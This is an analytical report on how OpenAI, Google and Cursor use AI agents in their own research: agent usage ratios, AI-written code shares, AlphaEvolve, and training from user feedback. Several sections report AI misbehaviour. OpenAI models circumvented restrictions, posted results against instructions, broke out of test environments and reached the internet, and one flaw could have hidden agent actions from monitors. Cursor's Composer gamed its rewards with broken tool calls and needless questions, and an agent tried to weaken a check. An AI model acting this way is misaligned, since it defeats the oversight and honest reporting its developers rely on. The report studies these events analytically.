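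Most of the rise was recent. From OpenAI's chart, Willison (2026) read a median of about $50 in April and $150 in June, then a plateau into July and a steep climb to about $600 in late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If so, part of the increase could reflect a higher price rather than more use. The climb also began around 20 July, when OpenAI restricted its training systems. Teams then had to rebuild their workflows, and they would naturally have used coding agents to do it. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

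### What an agent-workday measures

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June the ratio was below one, so it at least tripled in about two and a half months.

Four agents that run for 6.2 hours each make 24.8 agent-hours, and 24.8 divided by 8 is 3.1. Suppose that Dana starts four agents one morning:

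- Two try different repairs of the same script. She keeps one, which would have taken her three hours, and throws the other away.
- One watches a training run, which would have taken half an hour of her attention over the day.
- One writes a set of tests that would have taken her eight hours.

The agents did 11.5 hours of her work in 24.8 hours of running time. If she spent two hours instructing them and checking the results, she saved 9.5 hours. On another day, a single agent might finish in one hour what would have taken her a week, and its running time would then greatly understate its value. There is no fixed rate for converting running time into hours of human labour.

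*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) makes the same point and adds that the total includes agents that other agents started. Kahn, however, opens his article by saying that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, which OpenAI did not claim. OpenAI also repeats its figure to business customers in *The work now within reach*, as an example of how better models make more work worth doing.

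The ratio doesn't describe a typical researcher either. Ten researchers would total 31 agent-workdays if two of them ran ten each and the other eight averaged about 1.4. The gap between $600 and $7,000 suggests that use at OpenAI is at least that uneven.

### More experiments and fewer questions

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress than hours of runtime. Experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says the increase coincided with greater use of Codex but also with much more computing power.

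The August record is surprising because OpenAI had just paused or restricted much of its reinforcement learning. The pause may have raised the average by changing who counted as an active experimenter. Suppose 50 people run two large experiments a week and another 50 run ten small ones, for an average of six. If the first group has to stop, the average among those still active rises to ten, although the total falls from 600 to 500. OpenAI may also have had plenty of work that the restrictions didn't affect. Without the total number of experiments and some measure of their size, the record is weak evidence that research sped up.

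Researchers at OpenAI now ask other teams for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so it could spend the time improving its systems. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI is not aware of researchers moving to another channel run by people.

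When an agent answers a question well, it saves time for both the researcher who would have waited for a reply and the specialist who would have written it. People would have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help if the agent's answers didn't work. Better infrastructure could explain some of the decline, and the pause could explain some of it in July and August, because people didn't need help fixing experiments they weren't running.

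Fewer questions could make problems harder to fix, though. Suppose a broken script makes twenty people's machines skip files. The team in charge of the script learns that it is broken if those people ask why, but may never hear of the problem if their agents each find a way around it. The only evidence is then in the session records, where somebody has to look for it.

### Which parts of research the agents do

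When Epoch AI published its list of AI R&D tasks in June 2026, it suggested that companies could use the list to sort records of their own AI use. OpenAI used it to sort the tokens that its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August. The table gives the six phases with examples from Dana's case.

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether to delay a training run to look for a fault |
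| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | A plan for dividing files among machines |
| Build | Code and datasets | The corrected script |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching the new run for crashes |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Finding out why the mathematics score fell |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Warning colleagues about the earlier results |

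In January, most of the tokens went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, OpenAI saw increases in every kind of research activity, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. Anthropic's engineers similarly said that they keep design and direction for themselves.

Counting tokens understates planning because decisions take few tokens to write. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code and a 500-token recommendation to stop the project, the recommendation is about 1% of its output but may matter more than all the code. Anthropic's index avoids this problem by counting tasks. But even a generous correction would leave a large gap if planning is as rare as OpenAI says.

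The list may also become outdated. Epoch AI warns that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble present research, and may not need to write memos for one another as people do. If so, a fall in the share of tokens spent on communication could mean that agents had taken over more of the research.

### The automated research intern

Along with the snapshot, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Jungco traces the goal to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the deadline. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

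OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and judged the result. The definition has no minimum success rate, so a system that completes only one in ten three-day tasks could meet it. It also leaves open how much direction the person may give. The announcement is best read as OpenAI's judgement that agents now do this kind of work often enough to be useful.

OpenAI had an AI classifier examine its researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and decide whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

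So even if the agents had succeeded at all of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 50 without an intervention. If they succeeded at 70, they completed fewer than 35 without one. That looks far short of the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview.

The results come from different companies' models, and other differences could also explain the gap. OpenAI's six-month period includes older models, and real research is messier than a benchmark. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed, because a researcher may correct a slow approach just to save time.

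A system that needs interventions can still count as an intern, since OpenAI's definition includes human direction and human interns need help too. But interventions affect how much time the system saves. Users can do other things while an agent works if it needs only one sentence of advice in eight hours, but not if it may need advice at any moment. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks that take several days probably need more steering than tasks that take one day.

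### Faults that tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes a case in which internal use led to changes in a model. The general-purpose model can work on one problem for a very long time. It had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry before OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to it.

In this limited use the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying to get around it, and sometimes took a series of steps that each looked harmless but together led to something its user would not have approved. OpenAI withdrew access and worked on four things:

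- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because it had found its models were worse at this the longer they worked.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were low-severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

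OpenAI's account is better evidence for the repair route than the interviews about Claude Code, in which nobody traced a complaint to a change in training. OpenAI describes finding a failure in internal use, building a test based on it, changing the training and resuming use. It also says that better results on the new tests went along with safer behaviour in practice.

How much each change contributed is unclear, because OpenAI published no figures and the recreated situations tested the monitor along with the model. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards for those situations, so success on them provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. The repair made the model easier to trust with research, which doesn't necessarily make it better at research. Greater trust can still speed up OpenAI's research, since staff can't use a model that the company has withdrawn.

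The same model had produced at least one useful research result. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a better schedule for reducing the size of weight adjustments during training. The model posted the result outside the company, against its instructions. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other participants had seen it, and six later record entries, ranging from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. The idea might not help with large models, but people outside OpenAI could check that it worked, which they can't do for most of what the company reports about its agents.

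### The summer pause

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, and the same day it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kahn reports that a large group of agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's earlier repair had covered staff use of one model. OpenAI's monitoring did not yet cover every training run and test in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

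OpenAI soon restored a more limited version of the service, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

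Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July. A second restriction, from 7 August, allowed Astra to run only in more secure research environments, as OpenAI had preliminary evidence that it might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

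These three numbers are enough to work out how large Astra's share had been. Let *A* be the computing power that Astra-class models had before the restriction and *B* the computing power that all other models had. The increase in *B* equals 85% of the fall in *A*:

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

*B* was therefore about 2.93 times *A*, and Astra's share was 1 / (1 + 2.93), or about a quarter. With the total before the restriction set at 100, the change looks like this:

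| | Before 7 August | The following week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The one-quarter figure covers only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, and only the days just before 7 August. The July restrictions had already reduced Astra's allocation, so its earlier share may have been larger. Most of what Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went into testing the new safety and security measures.

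OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to models they could still use, and says staff reported finding other uses for the chips. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may shift computing power to other research without slowing AI development as a whole. But some of the 17.2% could have been recovery from the July shutdown. Teams working on other models had spent weeks adapting to the new environments, and those that finished in early August would have used more chips regardless of what happened to Astra.

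The same number of chips doesn't guarantee the same amount of progress, either. If an hour of computing on an older model is worth half as much to research as an hour on Astra, the value of the work falls from 25.5 + 37.3 = 62.8 to 10.4 + 43.7 = 54.1, or by 14%, although the total number of chips falls by only 2%. If the older models were just as useful for these experiments, almost nothing was lost. The loss therefore depends largely on whether researchers needed Astra itself or just a capable model to try ideas on.

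OpenAI wrote that the interruption came at great cost and delayed its most advanced research. It estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to become more and more of a bottleneck and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If he is right, a more capable agent won't speed up research until its developer can supervise it.

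### Eleven days without the best models

A broader pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it also resumed "internal inference" on 1 October, meaning that it was again running its most advanced models inside the company.

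For staff who relied on those models, this interrupted the internal feedback loop. It also gave OpenAI a chance to measure uplift by comparing how much code its researchers merged and how many experiments they completed before, during and after the 11 days. The comparison would be imperfect, because the company stopped training at the same time and many people were busy with security, but work that didn't depend on the paused training could still give a rough estimate. Researchers can't easily opt out of a company-wide pause, whereas METR's developers refused to work without AI.

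OpenAI used agents for the repairs as well. Teams of agents tried to escape from its restricted environments and found previously unknown faults in open-source software and in services that OpenAI runs. One fault was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, whose developers released corrected versions. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before training resumed. Finding such faults is skilled engineering work, and here it had a clear test of success, which was whether an agent escaped.

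On 22 October two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

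## Google's share of AI-written code and AlphaEvolve

In October 2024, Google said AI wrote 25% of its new code, and in April 2026 it reported 75%. Its engineers have described how they measure such shares and how they train models on records of their colleagues' work. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built a more direct feedback loop with AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write code that speeds up Gemini's own training.

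### What Google counted

In October 2024, Google announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Neither announcement defines AI-generated code.

In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that AI completed 50% of code characters. The main tool then was code completion, which suggests the next few words or lines while an engineer types. To get the 50% figure, they divided the characters in accepted suggestions by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters, leaving out pasted code. In October, Google announced a figure about half as high. AI's share is unlikely to have halved in four months, so the announcement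 probably used a different definition.

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured share of AI-written code depends heavily on whether pasted text is counted. Over four weeks in March 2025, code completion produced 28.7% of characters when the total included short pastes and 70.6% when it excluded them. These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 characters in the total with short pastes, about 287 came from AI, 120 from typing and 593 from short pastes.

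| Date | AI's share | What Google counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 50% | Accepted completions, with pastes left out of the total |
| October 2024 | More than 25% | Not defined |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Accepted completions, with short pastes in the total |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | Accepted completions, with pastes left out of the total |
| April 2025 | About 30% | Not defined |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | Not defined |
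| April 2026 | 75% | Not defined |

The April 2025 figure comes from *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). The 28.7% falls between that figure and the one from October 2024, so both announcements probably counted accepted completions and included pastes in the total.

The two latest figures must measure something else, or engineers must have changed how they work. If pasting still supplied 59% of characters, completions couldn't exceed 41% even if nobody typed anything. Code from agents is a likely explanation, since Pichai says Google is moving to agents, and an agent can copy code without an engineer pasting it. Google could also have changed the definition, for example by leaving out pastes, which would already have given 70.6% in March 2025, close to the 75% it announced a year later. So the rise from 25% to 75% doesn't show that AI's contribution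 tripled.

The share can also rise without a better model. Engineers often typed faster than the completion model could respond, so Tabachnyk's team changed the software to reuse earlier suggestions that still fitted. This and related changes raised AI's share by 41% in relative terms, which would take a share of 20% to about 28%. The measure counts characters as they enter the editor, even if the engineer later deletes them, whereas Anthropic's 80% refers to merged code.

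### A 10% gain in speed

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2025 *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai says the most important metric is how much AI has increased Google's engineering velocity. Google estimated the increase at about 10%, at a time when AI wrote around 30% of its code.

These figures are compatible. An engineer who works 10% faster finishes the same job in about 9% less time. If AI wrote 30% of the code and that code took the engineer no time, a 9% saving would require writing code to take up 30% of the working day without AI. If checking AI's code took a third as long as writing it, that share would have to be 45%.

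The real saving per character is probably smaller than this calculation assumes. The average accepted completion in March 2025 added 62 characters, roughly one line, and the lines that a model predicts best are often those that need the least thought. Engineers also spent time reading suggestions they then rejected, which made up 55% of those they had time to see. But AI helps with more than typing. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research programme DORA, analysed 1,110 survey responses from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025, and most of the comments concerned generating code, finding information, reviewing code and testing.

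Pichai's April 2026 post doesn't update the 10% figure. If an engineer used to spend 30% of the day writing code, and AI wrote 75% of that code without taking any of the engineer's time, the engineer would save 22.5% of the day and work about 1.3 times as fast. A larger gain would require AI to speed up other parts of the job, which agents may well do.

Pichai gives one example of a much larger gain, a complex code migration that agents and engineers together finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. A migration adapts existing code to a new system, which suits agents because the new program can be checked against the old one's behaviour. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such claims about time nearly impossible to check. If migrations took 5% of engineers' time and all of them became six times faster, engineers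 would finish their work only about 4% faster overall.

Google has more detailed evidence for a tool called Transform Code, which edits selected code in response to a short request such as "add tests". Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who started using it in 2024 with 18,000 who didn't. After adoption, users submitted 17.5% more code changes per month than expected from the comparison group's trend (confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). Their searches for information became 3.6% shorter, but the time they spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, didn't fall significantly.

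Developers who submit more changes but spend as long coding each one must be spending more time coding in total. Transform Code may have freed that time by reducing other work. Or developers may have tried the tool just as their projects entered a busy coding phase. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, so lasting differences between them are an unlikely explanation, but the timing could still be a coincidence. The effect was largest in the first two months, which the researchers think could reflect the tool's novelty, though a temporary busy phase would also fit.

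### Training on a private codebase

Google's engineers use internal libraries every day that don't appear in public code, so Google gives the Gemini models behind Transform Code extra training on its internal code and on the tool's editing format. For code completion, it trains models on records of engineers' keystrokes, which show what unfinished code looks like and what people type next.

Chandra and Tabachnyk also describe Google logs that connect different stages of the work: code edits, failed builds and the edits that fixed them, reviewers' comments, and the changes that engineers finally submitted. Together these resemble the broken script, the fix and the way of checking it that Dana's session left behind. In 2024, Google was already training models on accepted, rejected and corrected suggestions.

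The repairs to Transform Code are well documented. Its model tended to make unrequested edits and delete unfinished code. The team attributed this to training on finished, reviewed code, which differs from code that someone is still writing. When volunteers among Google's engineers rejected a suggestion, they could record the edit they had wanted. The team discarded unsuitable examples and trained the model on the rest.

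It then compared models trained with and without about 400 of these rewrites. Users accepted 63% of suggestions from the model trained with them and 55% from the model trained without them. On a separate set of rewrites, the number of edits in unrelated files fell from 13 to zero. This is stronger evidence for the repair route than either Anthropic or OpenAI has offered, because the team measured how much its colleagues' corrections improved a trained model.

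Still, a higher acceptance rate shows that engineers liked the suggestions better, but it doesn't show that they finished their work sooner. The researchers also improved a version of Gemini for Google's internal editor, and they don't report using the rewrites to train the Gemini models that customers get. Much of what such a version learns about Google's private libraries would be useless elsewhere. Another attempt, with about 200 example conversations about code, slightly lowered the acceptance rate.

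Google's size makes these effects easier to measure. In one month-long test of a button that made Transform Code easier to find, the team randomly assigned more than 10,000 engineers to each group. The button increased requests by 40%. Claude Code's developers, by contrast, often chose between versions based on colleagues' impressions.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code. When they do, Google gets no record of how Gemini would have handled the same work, but comparing Gemini with a rival could help Google's developers see what it lacks. The report doesn't provide enough information to reliably estimate how common this is.

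### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve doesn't depend on engineers noticing faults in a model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that searches for better programs in repeated rounds:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version.
2. AlphaEvolve selects an earlier version from its database and gives it to a Gemini model, along with other versions and their scores.
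3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The search also keeps some variety in the database, because otherwise it could keep refining one design and miss a better one that starts out slower. In tests on mathematical problems, results got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary part and gave the model the same starting program every time. Using only a small model also made results worse in the one test where they tried it. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements for the next Gemini.

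### One per cent off Gemini's training time

In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program for an operation that a chip performs repeatedly, in this case multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers). The chip has to divide each multiplication into blocks small enough to fit in its fastest memory, but if they are too small, it wastes time moving data. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices.

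AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the block size. The researchers collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half of them in the search and kept the rest to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. The evaluator timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. With the final rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

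From these two results it is possible to estimate how much of the training time the kernel took up. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, each operation took 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its previous time, a saving of 18.7%. Let *f* be the kernel's original share of training time:

*f* × 0.187 = 0.01

So *f* is about 5.3%, or about 4.3% if Google meant that the kernel took 23% less time. Google presumably rounded the 1% figure, so the actual value could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. With the first reading, that puts *f* between about 3% and 8%. At the central estimate, even an infinitely fast kernel would shorten training by only about 5%.

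Cutting one per cent from a 100-day training run saves one day, which is valuable when the run occupies thousands of expensive chips but hardly changes when the next model arrives. Using AlphaEvolve to find the improvement also saved engineering time. Novikov and colleagues say it replaced several months of dedicated work with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the work previously took weeks.

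Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. If Google cut training time by another 1% every six months, training would take about 10% less time after five years. For the feedback to be faster, AlphaEvolve would have to find much larger savings or improve something other than training speed. The researchers suggest training future base models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through search, which would make the models more capable, but in 2025 this was still a proposal.

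AlphaEvolve had also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, and no further job can then use them. The new rule matches jobs to machines more evenly and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The rule applies to all of Google's computing, so only part of the gain goes to AI research. By May 2025, Google had been using it for more than a year.

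AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one Gemini-era chip. Google's later design tools found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve just found it sooner. AlphaEvolve also made one version of the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster. That version helps a model answer users, so the speedup reduced the cost of running a model, not of training it.

### Results since 2025

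A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small store of quickly accessible data), a job that had previously taken months of intensive human work. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20% less extra data, and ideas from it led to ways to make software take up nearly 9% less storage. Google gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so these results show wider use of AlphaEvolve but not how much faster Google now trains its models.

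Google also offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This is a much larger gain than the 1% at Google, possibly because Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

Other developers have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system produced kernels that ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads, and that development took hours instead of weeks. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. A capable model, computing power and a good evaluator may be enough to get such results, so AlphaEvolve's success is not good evidence that Google benefits from its staff's early access to Gemini.

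### Why the method needs an automatic score

AlphaEvolve may try thousands of programs before it finds a good one. An engineer who spent ten minutes judging each of 5,000 candidates would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Automatic scoring avoids this work, and it also means that most of the model's ideas can be bad, as long as the evaluator rejects them and a few are good.

Kernels suit this method because a computer can check both whether the output is correct and how long the kernel took to run. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies a similar search to graphics chips. Besides a score, the model receives information on whether its program compiled, how fast it ran and what errors occurred, so it has something specific to correct in the next round.

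The score must measure what the engineer wants. If an evaluator relied on a check that the search could edit, AlphaEvolve could get a perfect score by changing the check and leaving the fault in place, as Dana's agent tried to do.

Google chose some tasks for AlphaEvolve in which a bad proposal could do little harm. In the training kernel, it could change how the chip divided a calculation but not the calculation itself. In the data centres, AlphaEvolve's rule could only rank machines that could already run the job. The FlashAttention work lacked this protection, so the evaluator compared each new version's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts checked the final code.

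Writing a good evaluator can itself be research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on the use of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out what they wanted the system to search for. They had to discover hidden constraints and find which scores would lead it to valid solutions.

Computing time also limits what AlphaEvolve can test. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring one candidate. That is enough to time a kernel or train a small model, but not to test whether a new training method improves a model of Gemini's size. If a full training run took three months, a laboratory running one at a time could test only four candidates a year. Researchers can test the method on small models first, but it may work there and fail at full scale. Someone then has to decide whether the small-scale result justifies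 a full run, because AlphaEvolve has no evaluator for that decision.

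## Cursor: turning its engineers' requests into tests and training data

AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate automatically. Most requests to a coding agent don't come with one, so Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, gets much of its feedback from people. It turns its engineers' requests into a benchmark and its users' reactions into rewards for training. The editor offers other developers' models, but Cursor also trains its own, including Tab, which completes code, and Composer, a coding agent. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has since acquired the company, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Cursor has published more than most developers about how it uses feedback to train models, but it measured its results itself, and outsiders can't see the underlying data.

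### A benchmark made from engineers' requests

Cursor's engineers noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched what developers thought of the models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. They built a benchmark, CursorBench, from their own coding sessions. To find tasks, Cursor uses a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). The request becomes the task, and the code becomes a reference solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's private codebase, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Cursor updates the tasks every few months.

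This method favours requests that the agent completed successfully. If an agent fails and the engineer writes the code by hand, there is no agent-written code to trace. Dana's request would qualify only because her agent eventually found the right fix.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, a program reports that it failed after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The engineer points to some code and logs and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a fault in a build tool, which preserves an error from an earlier attempt. In the other task, the agent has to find out how many of 954 saved chat responses repeat the beginning of a sentence over and over.

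Both tasks seem to come from work on Cursor's own AI systems. Judging by its file name, the code in the first one scores models' attempts at tasks. CursorBench therefore partly tests AI R&D, though Cursor doesn't say how large that part is.

The second task has an exact answer, but many requests allow several good solutions. Cursor uses AI agents as graders so a model can get credit for a solution that differs from the engineer's. Jain calls this grading reliable but doesn't say how often the graders agree with people. The main score measures correctness. Cursor also looks at code quality, cost and behaviour, such as whether an agent leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.

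| | CursorBench | Public benchmarks Cursor compares it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median size of the reference solution | 181 changed lines | 7 to 10 changed lines |
| Median length of the request | 390 characters | 1,185 to 3,055 characters |
| Source of the tasks | Cursor engineers' sessions | Mostly public code |
| Typical work | Features, investigations and repairs across several files | Mostly isolated bug fixes |

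Short requests are harder because the agent has to work out what the engineer wants. One CursorBench task consists of an error report and the word "fix". Cursor also argues that public benchmarks no longer separate good models from weaker ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, close to the 74.9% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.

In March 2026 Cursor claimed that CursorBench's private tasks completely avoided contamination by training data. Four months later, in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor admitted that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model it had trained with SpaceXAI. This gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor couldn't say how large the advantage was, so it left the score out of the announcement, and it removed the data for future models.

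There is little sign that Cursor designs the benchmark to favor its own models. Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.0 has Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 57.8%, ahead of Grok 4.7 at 46.3% and Composer 2.5, a much cheaper model, at 27.7%. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench results, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check.

### How Tab learns from accepted suggestions

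Tab tries to predict the programmer's next step after every action in the editor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they turn these responses into rewards. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

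0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

At *p* = 0.4 the average reward is 0.15, so training makes similar suggestions more likely. At *p* = 0.1 it is −0.15, so training pushes the model towards showing nothing. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs responses to the current version of the model. Each update changes which suggestions Tab makes, so responses to an older version are a poor guide to the next adjustment. Cursor therefore has to release new versions constantly. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours.

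The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and were distracted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

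### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who directs the agent is not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor also trains the agent on real sessions:

1. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
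2. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. It runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests to make sure that nothing important has got worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

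One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In each cycle, Cursor updates the model based on users' responses, then uses tasks from its own engineers to help decide whether the updated model is good enough to release.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Agent edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes, 100 dissatisfied messages became about 97, which is a small gain. Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how many cycles the improvements took. But the comparison measures how training affected use, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a measurement for its coding agent.

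### Models that pleased the measure

Training on responses also taught Composer ways to get better rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't earn a bad reward.

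The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Its average reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it scores better by making a broken call, which counts as 0. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back when its chances were poor, but the same incentive led Composer to make broken calls instead of attempting hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

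A second fault was harder to define. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a bad reward for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Some requests do need clarification, but without a fix, the share of sessions with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This holds only if users notice the problem while Cursor is still collecting their responses. At the time, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a user accepted an edit that weakened a check, like the one Dana's agent tried to make, the harm might not appear until much later. Training could then reward the edit, because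 it would stay in the codebase and nobody would complain.

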